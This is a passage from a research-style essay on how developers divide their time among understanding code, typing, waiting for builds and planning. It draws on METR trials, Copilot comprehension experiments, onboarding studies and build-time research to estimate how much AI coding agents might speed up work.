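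The other difficulty is deciding what counts as time spent on a task. Some developers started an agent on one issue and worked on something unrelated until it finished. If a developer spends five minutes writing instructions, leaves the agent running for 40, and spends ten checking the result, the issue takes 55 minutes by the clock but 15 minutes of the developer's attention. These two measures are fairly close when one person types one solution, but they diverge when several agents run at once. Participants told METR that they found it hard to report their time.

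METR also looked for a less expensive source of evidence, and one of its researchers analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code in January 2026. The researcher measured time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several sessions were active. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output without AI. The ratio of estimated time without AI to measured time with it ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven staff members.

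The researcher treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity. On 34 test cases, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates, and were usually too high. In a sample of eight pull requests from one staff member, work that would never have happened without AI made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. The staff member with the highest ratio also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 main agents on active days, while the others averaged 1.05 to 1.52.

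The ten-minute windows count silence differently than the log studies do. If someone spends 25 minutes reading an agent's code and thinking about its design without sending a message, the method may leave out much of that time. It is a reasonable way to estimate a large speedup, but it can't show how much of the remaining human time is planning. If planning and review become a larger share of the job as agents do more of the typing, the method will miss more of what people do.

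### Finishing a change without understanding the code

If programmers spend much of their day understanding code, it matters whether their tasks require that much understanding. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) tested this with 15 graduate students and an unfamiliar sports web application of about 3,800 lines. The students had 30 minutes to add a feature without AI, then 30 minutes to add a similar one with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes code inside the editor. After each session, they took a 15-point test on how the existing code worked.

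With Copilot, the students finished the first of the feature's three parts in about ten and a half minutes, compared with 21 without it. They passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 automated tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores were 48% with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Students who passed more tests with Copilot didn't reliably understand more. One passed all 13 but scored only five points on the comprehension test.

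The session with Copilot always came second, after the students had spent half an hour in the same application, so practice probably explains some of the gain in speed. Practice should also have raised the comprehension scores, but they didn't rise. With only 15 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

The test included questions about what would happen if a certain piece of code were removed, which require a little lookahead. Students scored 57% on these without Copilot and 50% with it, again not a reliable difference. One student passed nine of the automated tests in the Copilot session but scored zero on these questions. In that case at least, the student could add a working feature without being able to predict the effects of changing the code around it.

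We should distinguish the understanding a task requires from the understanding people acquire only because they have no other way to do it. Without Copilot, students had to read through files to find where a change belonged, and that reading would count towards the human completion time. With Copilot, they could describe the feature and test the result, so much of the reading was necessary only without Copilot. The experiment shows that a person can skip some of the understanding, but the change still required information about the code, which Copilot had access to.

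Students who scored higher on comprehension in the Copilot session also used Copilot differently. The eight higher scorers spent 21% of their time writing code and 8% looking at Copilot's responses, compared with 11% and 24% for the other seven. The higher scorers went from writing code to viewing it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the lower scorers. Better programmers may check their work more, so this doesn't establish that checking improves understanding.

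People who skip understanding the code may also lose time later. Qiao and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had built a web application with a coding agent did better at first, but had no advantage when they later had to extend it without help. If a task ends when the tests pass, its completion time doesn't include any time lost later.

### What agents left unfinished

METR measured a similar gap using issues from its own trial. For its *Research Update* of August 2025, researchers gave 18 of the issues to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no human help. The project maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests, which the agent couldn't see, in 38% of attempts. The researchers reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

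| Problem | Among 11 that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish the four changes that passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours that issues in the sample took the maintainers. The estimate is rough, covers only four cases, and didn't come from the maintainers. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, and newer agents may well leave less undone. Still, the estimate suggests that a good part of an expert's time on a real issue goes to work that an automatic test of the main function doesn't check.

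Most of this unfinished work doesn't seem to require thinking several steps ahead. A missing page of documentation or a badly formatted line is visible in the change itself, and the project's written rules or neighbouring files show how to fix it. These fixes still add minutes to the time a person takes to finish the task.

Code can work and still be brittle or hard to maintain. METR found such problems in two of the four changes that passed the tests. These problems do harm when somebody has to modify the code months later, so choosing a better structure can require looking well beyond the current issue. An automatic test run at the end of the task cannot detect a bad choice of structure. An agent can therefore get credit for a task while making its most far-reaching decision badly, even when the expert whose time set the task's rating took care to make it well.

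## How much of the time is the cost of not knowing the codebase?

Outside contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on four small issues in METR's own code. If missing context explains the whole gap, the contractors spent 80% to 94% of their time making up for what they didn't know. These tasks were very short, though, and the share is probably much lower on longer ones.

### METR's experiment on its own code

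Kwa and colleagues picked five recent issues from an internal METR repository and split one, which described two unrelated jobs, to make six tasks. They recorded how long METR's staff took to resolve the issues as part of their normal work, and also asked outside baseliners to attempt them.

Maintainers then graded the solutions as if they were reviewing pull requests. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if they had only small quibbles, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

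| Issue | Maintainer's time | Baseliner's time | Baseliner's score | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16.2 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 5.7 |
| 9, first part | 235 minutes | None | None | None |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (on a slightly different version) | 1 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 20 minutes | None | None | None |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 18.6 |

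Issue 1 was an error message from a step that couldn't save a chart because part of the file path didn't exist. Issue 11, mentioned earlier, was to add simple comments to ten files. Issue 8 was one sentence: "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." Bootstrapping means repeating a calculation on random resamples of the data to see how much the answer varies. A maintainer would know which weights the sentence refers to and where the resampling code is. The baseliner spent nearly two hours on issue 8, and the result still needed changes.

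Baseliners often didn't know the tools and techniques the repository relied on. As examples, Kwa and colleagues give the baseliners' questions "what is DVC?" (a tool for tracking data and the steps that process it) and "what is bootstrapping again?"

Knowing the code also helped people judge solutions. Contractors took an average of eight minutes to grade one, and maintainers took three and a half. Maintainers' grades correlated with each other at 88 to 91%, compared with 50 to 60% for contractors' grades. Contractors took only 2.3 times as long to grade, so how much time missing context adds depends heavily on the kind of work.

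### From a ratio to a share

Suppose a maintainer takes time *T* and a newcomer takes *k* times as long. If the two differ only in context, the newcomer would also take *T* after learning what the maintainer knows. The rest of the newcomer's time is the cost of missing context, and its share of the total is

$$\frac{kT - T}{kT} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

This gives 80% for *k* = 5 and 94% for *k* = 18. Across the four issues with times for both groups, the baseliners took a total of 356 minutes and the maintainers took 35, so *k* is about 10 and the share is 90%.

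When *k* is large, an error in the times changes the share much less than the ratio. The maintainers' times are all multiples of five minutes, so the five minutes for issue 11 might really have been three or seven. The ratio would then be 31 or 13, but the share would be 97% or 92%.

The maintainers' times also limit how much planning these issues required of someone who knew the code. The maintainers did all their planning, typing and testing in five to 20 minutes, which is at most 6% of the baseliner's time on issue 1 and 18% on issue 8. The baseliners may have planned more, since a newcomer sometimes has to work out consequences that a maintainer remembers, but adding comments to ten files probably didn't require much planning.

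### Were the contractors just slower?

The formula holds only if the contractors would have matched the maintainers had they known the code. Albanie, in a comment on METR's paper, attributes the gap mostly to the time it takes to get to know a project, which the maintainers had already spent. But he notes that METR probably also selects staff who are good at tasks like these. Kwa and colleagues, though, think their baseliners are likely much more skilled than the average software engineer.

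Some of the gap comes from a lack of general knowledge. Bootstrapping is a standard technique, not specific to METR's code, so time spent looking it up is not due to unfamiliarity with the codebase.

The ratio of 5.7 for issue 8 is too low, because the baseliner would have needed more than 113 minutes to produce something the maintainers could merge. METR's usual bonuses for finishing quickly would also narrow the gap, if they applied here.

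A famous figure exaggerates how much skill could explain differences in the time programmers take. In a 1966 experiment, Grant and Sackman had 12 experienced professionals debug programs they had written themselves, and reported that the slowest took 28 times as long as the fastest (170 hours against six). Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, went back to the raw data and found that this comparison mixed two working conditions. Half of the programmers debugged at a terminal, while the other half submitted their programs and waited two hours for each result. Within either group, the largest ratio was 14. Three of the 12 had also written their programs in assembly language, which is much closer to machine instructions than the recommended language. Two of those three were the slowest of all, and without the three the largest ratio falls to 9.5.

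Comparing the slowest person with the fastest is misleading because the ratio tends to grow as more people take part. Prechelt instead compared the typical person in the slower half of each group with the typical person in the faster half, using 1,491 work times from 614 people on 61 tasks. The slower half usually took less than twice as long as the faster half, although programming tasks varied more. The slowest quarter typically took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. Most of these people were computer science students, and some handed in unfinished or faulty work, so the spread among professionals who must finish the job could be wider. He does cite a field study of 166 professionals in which the ratio between halves was 1.9.

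*Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) examines another of Prechelt's datasets, in which Java programmers took between 3.8 and 63 hours on one task. The slowest programmer took about 17 times as long as the fastest, but the typical programmer in the slower half took only 2.55 times as long as the typical programmer in the faster half.

We can use that wider spread to check whether the METR gap might be due to chance. If times follow a log-normal distribution with a ratio of 2.55 between halves, and we pick two people at random, the first takes at least five times as long as the second in about one pair out of 20, and at least 14 times as long in fewer than one pair out of 200. In METR's four comparisons, one ratio was above five and the other three were about 14 or more, all in the same direction. Ordinary variation between people is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap,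 but it could explain part of it, particularly if METR's staff are unusually fast at this kind of work.

To allow for that, suppose the contractor would take *s* times as long as the maintainer even with the same context. The share of the contractor's time due to missing context becomes 1 − *s/k*.

| Time the contractor would need with full context | Share due to missing context, *k* = 5 | Share due to missing context, *k* = 18 |
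|---|---|---|
| Same as the maintainer | 80% | 94% |
| Twice the maintainer's | 60% | 89% |
| Three times the maintainer's | 40% | 83% |

Missing context accounts for most of the time at the ratios METR measured on three of its four issues, even with a generous allowance for skill. It may account for less than half at the bottom of the range of ratios.

### What a newcomer has to find out

Kwa and colleagues give the example of a maintainer fixing a bug in their package. The maintainer guesses the cause from past bugs, finds the faulty code quickly because it is familiar, and knows the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair. An outsider has to search for the cause and the faulty code, and the priorities may not be written down anywhere.

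*Moving into a New Software Project Landscape* (Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with 18 people who had joined existing projects at IBM, most of them experienced developers. Getting a working set of tools took between one week and two months. The causes of delay included waiting for purchase approval or passwords and following badly outdated installation instructions. One developer lost about a week this way and described it as "confusing, but not difficult".

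Most of the newcomers' first tasks depended on knowing the detailed design of particular components and how those components behaved when running. This was often the least documented part of the project, so the newcomers asked colleagues, looked for examples, and used trial and error. On teams that rarely checked on their progress, they could be stuck for a few hours to a few days before asking for help.

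They also had to learn why the code was the way it was. One developer was working on a bug report when a colleague told him that the behaviour was intentional, because a standard required it. Without that conversation he might have changed code that was already correct, so the missing context would have affected his decision as well as the time he took.

A newcomer doesn't need to know the whole system. One interviewee estimated that he knew about 5% of his product, yet he felt able to handle most tasks because he knew where to look when there was a bug and where to put a new feature. Another fixed a bug by the end of his first day. Knowing roughly where things are therefore helps people long before they understand the code in general.

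In *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects*, Sim and Holt (1998) studied four recent hires at a large software company. According to Dagenais and colleagues' summary, the three who began with low-level details did better than the one who tried to understand the architecture first. Mentoring helped the new hires but took up the mentors' time. An hour that an experienced colleague spends explaining the code is also due to missing context, though a comparison like METR's wouldn't include it in the experienced colleague's time.

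In *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues at Microsoft used records of code changes from eight product groups with several thousand developers to measure how many months new hires took to match the median existing employee. New hires caught up first on the number of changes they submitted, then on lines changed, and last on files changed. Microsoft kept the actual times confidential, but as a share of the longest time in the data, catching up took 32 to 45% for changes, 45 to 81% for lines and 68 to 100% for files. This order makes sense because changing many files generally requires knowing how they fit together.

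New hires with experience elsewhere didn't get up to speed faster. The median hire with at least a year of experience took about 20% longer than the median entry-level hire to submit a first change, and about 22% longer to catch up on files changed. Companies may well give experienced people harder work, so these figures don't show that experience slows anyone down, but they do suggest that general skill does little to make up for not knowing the project.

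In a later paper on the same subject, Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues (2017) say that new hires often need several weeks to become as productive as existing employees. Kwa and colleagues cite onboarding times of a few weeks to more than a year. People also complete tasks during these periods, so not all of the time goes to learning.

### Does the factor hold for longer tasks?

Commentators on METR's paper disagree about how to apply the factor of 5 to 18. Some divide all of METR's ratings by it, arguing that people who know their codebase would finish the same tasks that much faster. Others expect the factor to shrink to perhaps 2 to 4 on a month of work, and to nearly 1 on some month-long tasks. They argue that most of the learning only has to be done once, and that someone who works in a codebase for a month is no longer a newcomer by the end.

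The table applies both assumptions to two tasks, one that would take a newcomer four hours and one that would take a newcomer 160 hours, or about a month of work. The second row assumes that the factor falls by the same proportion each time the task doubles in length, starting from a range of 5 to 18 at an hour and a half, which is about how long METR's baseliners took. The third row assumes that not knowing the codebase adds a fixed 80 minutes to every task.

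| Assumption | 4-hour task: time with context | 4-hour task: share due to missing context | 160-hour task: time with context | 160-hour task: share due to missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The factor stays at 5 to 18 | 13 to 48 minutes | 80 to 94% | 9 to 32 hours | 80 to 94% |
| The factor falls gradually to 2 to 4 at 160 hours | 18 to 58 minutes | 76 to 92% | 40 to 80 hours | 50 to 75% |
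| Learning always costs 80 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes | 33% | 158 hours 40 minutes | Under 1% |

At four hours, a gradual decline gives nearly the same answer as a constant factor. The two sides disagree mostly about the month-long task, where someone with context would need one to four working days on the first assumption and one to two working weeks on the second.

The 80 minutes in the last row is the average extra time that baseliners took compared with maintainers in METR's own results (76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes). The maintainer spent four times as long on issue 8 as on each of the other three, but the baseliner's extra time was only slightly higher. A one-off delay would produce this pattern. If baseliners were slower by a constant factor, the extra time on issue 8 would have been about four times as large. This is weak evidence, because only one of the four issues took a maintainer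 longer than five minutes, and the baseliner hadn't properly finished that one.

METR found a similar pattern in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source projects. Annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, and METR timed its own baseliners on six of the issues. The baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on the four issues that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes. Their typical time was 33 minutes, more than eight times the middle of the annotators' range, which was about four minutes. The gap almost disappeared on the two issues expected to take between one and four hours, where the typical time was 132 minutes against 120. The annotators may have been too optimistic about easy fixes, but these results also fit a fixed amount of added time better than a constant multiplier.

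But learning the codebase can't take a fixed 80 minutes when the work lasts a month, because a long project usually involves more parts of the codebase and a developer has to learn each one. On a 160-hour task, a factor of 2 to 4 would mean 80 to 120 hours of learning, or two to three working weeks. Unlike 80 minutes, that is at least compatible with the several weeks that new hires at Microsoft often needed.

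Skill differences probably don't shrink in the same way on longer tasks. Prechelt found no sign that the ratio between slower and faster people's times grows with task length. If anything, it falls slightly, but none of his experiments lasted close to a month. If missing context matters less on long tasks, differences in skill would account for more of the remaining gap.

Dividing every rating by 5 to 18 is also a problem because METR designed most of its rated tasks, though not the internal issues, to need little context. On a self-contained task, there may be no insider who could finish in a tenth of the time. Even so, the baseliners in the 50 recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding (passing network traffic from one machine to another). Somebody who did such work every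 week would save much of that time, but knowing a particular codebase wouldn't help with it, because this is general knowledge.

The newcomer's time may be more useful than the maintainer's for rating how hard a task is for AI agents. Kwa and colleagues also gave the internal issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all released in 2024. The agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, and less often than the maintainers' times predicted. In about 30 attempts, none of them added the comments that had taken a maintainer five minutes. They knew the tools and techniques that baseliners had to look up, but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase.

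Albanie expects agents to overcome much of this difficulty, because they can take in information far faster than people. At the time, agents typically had no access to the chat threads, emails, plans and records of earlier work that employees learn from. With that access, an agent might learn in minutes what takes a new employee weeks. Human completion times would then include many hours of learning that have little to do with how hard the task is for an agent.

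The most informative missing measurement is a baseliner's time on the first part of issue 9, which took a maintainer 235 minutes. A baseliner should need a little over five hours if missing context adds a fixed 80 minutes, but between 20 and 70 hours if baseliners still take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

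## How much is typing, and how much is waiting for tools?

Typing probably takes about 5% of a working day, and perhaps 10% or more of a task that is mostly writing new code. The share spent waiting is less certain. In recorded programming sessions, running the program took roughly a quarter of the time, but some of that went to trying the program out and studying the results. People also read, plan and answer email while they wait.

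### Counting keystrokes

Card, Moran and Newell (1980), in *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems*, proposed a way to predict how long an expert will take to do a given task on a given computer system. An analyst lists the small actions the task requires and adds up a standard time for each:

$$T = n_K t_K + n_P t_P + n_H t_H + n_M t_M + W$$

Each *n* is the number of times an action occurs, and each *t* is how long it takes. The values below come from *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993).

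| Symbol | Action | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| K | Pressing a key | 0.28 for an ordinary user, 0.12 for an expert typist |
| P | Pointing at something with the mouse | 1.1 |
| H | Moving a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 |
| M | A routine thought, such as recalling a file name | 1.2 |
| W | Waiting for the computer | Depends on the system |

Suppose a programmer runs some tests by typing a 12-character command and pressing Enter. Deciding to run the tests and recalling the command take two routine thoughts, or 2.4 seconds. The 13 keystrokes take 3.6 seconds. The whole action takes six seconds, plus any time spent waiting for the tests.

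The model works only for practised users doing routine work without mistakes. Kieras says that M stands for the pauses of about a second in such work, not for lengthy problem-solving. The model can therefore estimate only how long it takes to enter a solution the user has already found.

### How long a patch takes to type

In a much larger and more recent study of typing speed, *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), about 169,000 volunteers each copied 15 English sentences. They averaged 51.6 words a minute, or 258 characters, since a word in this kind of study is any five characters.

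A four-hour task might end with 40 new lines of code, each 40 characters long. At 250 characters a minute, those 1,600 characters take 6.4 minutes to type, or 2.7% of the four hours. The slowest tenth of the volunteers typed fewer than about 26 words a minute. At 26 words a minute, the same code would take 12.3 minutes, still only about 5% of the time.

The volunteers pressed 1.17 keys for every character in the finished text, and 6.3% of their keystrokes were on the Backspace or Delete key. The measured speed includes the time these corrections took. But the volunteers were mostly young people who had gone to a website to test their typing, and they copied plain sentences with simple punctuation. Code has more brackets, underscores and capital letters, which slow people down, but code editors save keystrokes by completing long names.

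The forty-line figure was made up. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports the average size of real fixes in that benchmark, grouped by how long annotators thought an engineer who knew the code would need to write them. The last two columns below assume 40 characters a line and a typing speed of 250 characters a minute.

| Annotators' estimate | Average lines changed | Typing time | Share of the estimated time |
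|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 5 | 48 seconds | 5% or more |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 14 | 2 minutes 14 seconds | 4 to 15% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 50 | 8 minutes | 3 to 13% |

The top of each range applies only if someone finishes an average-sized fix in the shortest time for its group. Newcomers would be nearer the bottom or below it, since they type about the same amount but take longer over everything else. The two METR baseliners typically took 132 minutes on issues in the longest group, and eight minutes of typing is 6% of that.

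These line counts can overstate or understate the amount of typing. Changing one name in a line takes a few keystrokes, yet it counts as a whole changed line. But the counts leave out new tests, because the benchmark stores them separately from the fix. If the tests are as long as the fix, the typing time doubles.

Programmers also write code that they later throw away. If the programmer with the 40-line patch types three times as much text as survives, or 4,800 characters, the typing takes 19 minutes. Deleting a block of code with the mouse takes just under five seconds by Kieras's values, including a routine thought and moving the hand to the mouse and back, so 30 deletions add a little over two minutes. The total is about 21.5 minutes, or 9% of the four hours.

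The method overestimates typing time for larger changes. For the 95 benchmark issues in METR (2026), the original human fixes averaged about 17 changed lines. For the 18 harder issues in METR's August 2025 research update, they averaged more than 500. At 40 characters a line, 500 lines would take 80 minutes to type, but maintainers took an average of 1.3 hours (78 minutes) to do all the work on one of those issues.

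They can't have typed all of that by hand. A few very large patches may have raised the average, and large patches often contain text that someone moved, copied or generated with a tool. The patches also came from a trial in which METR allowed AI on about half of the issues. The number of lines in a long patch is therefore a poor guide to typing time.

Counting actual keystrokes avoids this problem. In *Using Naturalistic Typing to Update Architecture Typing Constants*, Burns, Ritter and Zhang (2016) logged the keystrokes of 45 students and staff at Penn State University as they used their own computers as usual. A typical session lasted a little over eight hours and contained about 7,700 keystrokes. People averaged 195 milliseconds per key while typing continuously. At that speed, 7,700 keystrokes would take 25 minutes, or 5% of the session.

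That figure includes email and everything else people typed, and probably few of the participants programmed all day. It varied more than twentyfold between participants. Still, it is close to the 5% for editing measured in programmers' keystroke logs.

### Why recordings show more writing than logs

Video studies report that writing code takes a much larger share of time than the logs show, because they time whole stretches of work, while the logs time only bursts of keystrokes. If a programmer has a file open for four minutes and types for only 12 seconds, a log records 5% of that time as editing, while a video label may cover all four minutes.

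In *Edit-Run Behavior in Programming and Debugging*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2021) used a video dataset in which "editing a file" meant opening a file and changing its contents. They combined this with browsing files to make an "edit step", which took up more than half of the average cycle of editing and running a program. An edit step can therefore include a lot of reading and thinking, and sometimes very little typing.

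Google measures something in between. In their talk *Measuring Developer Productivity*, Jaspan and Green (2024) explained that Google sorts records from its programming tools by person and time, then groups events that belong to the same task and are less than ten minutes apart. One resulting measure, "active coding time", can include a nine-minute pause to think. The log studies would discard that pause because it lasted more than five minutes.

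Even the narrowest measure of typing depends on which pauses it includes. Burns and colleagues counted keystrokes as continuous if they were no more than two seconds apart, and found that the average time per key was sensitive to this limit. A longer limit would include more pauses and make typing appear slower.

By the narrow measure, a person would save about 5% of their time on an ordinary day if text appeared instantly, as it nearly does when an AI writes the code. The larger shares from video include time spent deciding what to write, so they don't mean that half of the work is mechanical.

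### Editing and running

Programmers usually edit a little, run the program to see what happened, and edit again. Alaboudi and LaToza analysed 28 hours of video in which 11 professionals, each with at least seven years of experience, streamed their work on open-source projects, including the Firefox browser and the data-transfer library curl. The researchers divided the videos into debugging, which starts when a developer encounters a fault, and programming, which is everything else.

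| | Programming | Debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edit-run cycles | 207 | 581 |
| Average length of a cycle | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Average share of a cycle spent on the edit step | 59% | 53% |
| Average share of a cycle spent on the run step | 26% | 42% |

The rest of each cycle went to activities such as looking things up, searching the codebase or installing a library. Edit steps lasted about a minute on average and were twice as long in programming as in debugging. Run steps lasted about half a minute in both. Running took a larger share of a debugging cycle mainly because people edited less between runs.

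These percentages are averages over cycles, so a 20-second cycle counts as much as a ten-minute one. To estimate the share of total time, we can multiply the 788 cycles by half a minute of running each, which gives about 6.6 hours, or 23% of the time recorded.

Most of the time in run steps may not have been waiting. Run steps include stepping through the program with a debugger and reading its internal values. Developers read those values, through a debugger or logs, in 23% of run steps. Only 18% of run steps were automated tests, and in the rest developers ran the program by hand. For example, a developer working on a screen recorder might start it, click a few buttons and look at the result, and a faster computer would shorten only the startup.

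Comparing developers by programming language gives a hint of how much time was spent waiting. Code in some languages must be compiled, or translated into machine instructions, before it can run. Debugging cycles averaged 108 seconds for the five developers using these languages and 70 seconds for the six using languages that run more directly. Programming cycles differed less, averaging 186 and 169 seconds. Compiling could explain these gaps, but so could other differences between the 11 developers and their 11 projects.

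Developers fixed a fault after an average of seven cycles. Because results came back in about a minute, they could test a change without first working out all its effects. Each failed attempt added about a minute to the task.

### How long builds and tests take

Larger projects also have slower checks than those a developer runs after each small edit. Under continuous integration, a server builds the whole project and runs its tests whenever someone submits a change. In the interviews reported in *Uncovering the Benefits and Challenges of Continuous Integration Practices* (2021), one organisation's builds took between one minute and a few hours, depending on the project, though its typical applications were quick to build. Another's took 10 to 20 minutes, partly because it valued thorough testing over speed. One interviewee described how annoying it is when a build runs for 40 minutes and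 then fails, and the developer has to find the cause and submit the change again.

Three 15-minute runs would take 45 minutes, or 19% of a four-hour task, if the developer did nothing else in the meantime. On a project with one-minute builds, the same three runs would take 1.25% of the time, even though the developer might make the same decisions on both projects.

Part of the wait also comes from choices unrelated to the task. In *The Cost of Downgrading Build Systems*, a case study of the Kubernetes project, Ranjan, Alfadel and colleagues (2025) note that teams sometimes abandon a faster build tool for one that is easier to maintain. Every later task on the project may then take longer.

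A flaky build can fail and then pass on the same code, so developers rerun it to find out whether the failure was real. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) adds up the delay over all the reruns and calls it "waiting time", whether developers sat waiting or did something else. This is a sensible measure of how late the build result arrives, but it can be far longer than the time anyone spent idle.

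Most records of build times measure how long the machine ran. They don't show how much of that time a person lost, which depends on what the person did during the build. *Characterizing and Predicting the Longest CI Builds in Machine Learning Projects* (2026) finds that earlier research on predicting build times often treats a build as a single duration.

### What people do while they wait

In the videos that Alaboudi and LaToza analysed, three of the 11 developers checked their issue tracker or messages while the program compiled or the tests ran. This didn't lengthen the cycles, because they would have been waiting anyway. Such gaps occurred during the run step in only about 5% of programming cycles and 1.5% of debugging cycles. Half a minute leaves little time to do anything else, and people streaming to an audience may also be less inclined to switch tasks.

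Waiting for AI has similar effects. Becker and colleagues report that one developer in METR's 2025 trial waited a couple of minutes for larger changes, and another looked at Twitter while waiting. A third never waited more than about 20 seconds.

*Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 4* (Jaspan and Green, 2023) examines how Google developers react to the length and predictability of builds. According to a summary by DX, a newsletter on developer productivity, Jaspan and Green used records from programming tools to measure how soon developers left a task during a build and how long they took to return. They found no build time below which developers reliably stayed on task, although they had expected one. Every reduction in build time made developers more likely to stay and quicker to return, though long builds needed proportionally larger cuts to have a visible effect.

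For two weeks, Google also surveyed developers as they started a build, asking how long they expected it to take and what they did in the meantime. Developers chose what to do based on their expectations, which were often wrong. Someone who expects a build to take an hour may go to lunch, and if it finishes in ten minutes, the result goes unused for the other 50. A reliable estimate could therefore save developers time without making the build faster.

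### What a wait adds to a task

The keystroke-level model already allows for some of this. Kieras defines W as the time a user must wait before continuing, which may be less than the time the computer needs, because the user can do something useful in the meantime. For programming, we also need to count the time lost after the build has finished. The time a build adds to a task is

$$C = L - u + r + c$$

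where *L* is the length of the build, *u* is the time during it that the developer spends on work the task needs anyway, *r* is how late the developer returns, and *c* is the time it takes to remember what they were doing.

Suppose a developer starts a ten-minute test run, spends seven minutes of it reading the next function that has to change, and is idle for the other three. Assuming that returning to the results takes no extra time, the run adds three minutes to the task. Instant tests would save only those three minutes, because the developer would still have to spend seven minutes reading.

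Suppose the developer answers email during the same run and returns four minutes after it ends. According to LinkedIn's guide to developer productivity, people may switch to something else if a wait lasts longer than 30 to 60 seconds, and may then need up to 10 to 15 minutes to get back into their work. If this developer takes eight minutes to do that, the run adds 10 + 4 + 8 = 22 minutes to the task, so making the tests instant would save more than twice the length of the run.

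Of those 22 minutes, the developer spent 14 on email and eight getting back into the code. If the email needed answering anyway, only the eight minutes were lost. A clock that ran from the start of the task to the end would include all 22 minutes, while one that stopped during the email would include only eight. GitHub (2022) estimates the cost of slow builds twice, once assuming that developers wait for the whole build and once assuming that they switch to other work.

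Google's experiment suggests that build delays can have large knock-on effects. The company gave faster build machines to 15% of its developers without telling them, which cut the median developer's build times by only a few seconds. DX reports that the developers' behaviour did not change for two months. In the third month, they ran one more build a week on average than developers on the old machines and submitted 24 more lines of code. On small and medium changes, their active coding time was 11% shorter and the total time from first edit to submission was 14% shorter. The researchers extended the experiment by two months, and the new behaviour persisted.

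A few seconds per build seems too little to explain an 11% saving directly. Suppose a change takes an hour of active time and 20 builds, each five seconds faster. The faster builds save 100 seconds, or under 3% of the hour, whereas an 11% saving is more than six and a half minutes. Staying on task could account for the difference. But the median doesn't show how much the slowest builds improved. They may have improved by much more, so some of the saving could still come directly from shorter builds.

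People may also respond to faster builds by running more of them. In an example from LinkedIn's guide, a developer whose tests take two seconds can run them every time they save a file, while one whose tests take ten minutes might not run them even before asking for a review. Total waiting time could then be similar for both developers, although the first has checked the code far more often.

Waiting and planning can overlap. METR's labellers would have marked a wait as compiling even if the developer was working out what to do next. Estimating planning time by subtracting reading, typing and waiting from the total would therefore miss any planning people did while they waited.

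Slow tools may even make programmers plan more. A programmer who gets an answer in two seconds loses almost no time by guessing. When the programmers in Grant and Sackman's 1966 experiment worked without a terminal, they waited two hours for each result, so they had good reason to trace through the program in their heads before submitting it.

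## How much of the time is deliberate planning?

Logs and recordings of programmers at work are consistent with deliberate planning taking anywhere from almost none to about 70% of their time. Studies in which people think aloud suggest the lower part of that range, though they rarely report how long each activity took. Some planning also happens before measurement begins.

Planning is hard to time because a programmer choosing between two designs presses no keys and usually has code on the screen, which can look like reading. Reading can also be part of planning. Corritore and Wiedenbeck, in *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers*, describe an earlier experiment by Littman and colleagues, in which programmers who studied a whole program before changing it succeeded more often than those who read only what they thought they needed.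 Littman and colleagues thought broad reading helped people notice how a change would interact with code elsewhere. Someone who reads a file to find out what a change might break is reading and planning at once, so that time can't be divided between the two.

Corritore and Wiedenbeck had 30 professionals study an airline database program of about 800 lines for half an hour, then make two changes to it about a week later. The programmers opened 75% of the files while studying, 46% during the first change and 39% during the second. During the changes, they may have opened files to refresh their memories or to check the consequences of an edit they had in mind, but a list of opened files doesn't show which.

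### A floor and a ceiling

Since planning can't be measured directly, the next best thing is to bound it. Let *V* be the time when a person is visibly thinking, *U* the pauses that nobody can explain, and *R* the time spent reading. Planning time *P* then lies roughly in the range

$$V \le P \le V + U + R$$

Both the floor and the ceiling are approximate. The floor, *V*, can be too high because someone who looks deep in thought may be working out what a function does, or thinking about something unrelated to the task. The ceiling leaves out any planning people do while they type or wait for tests.

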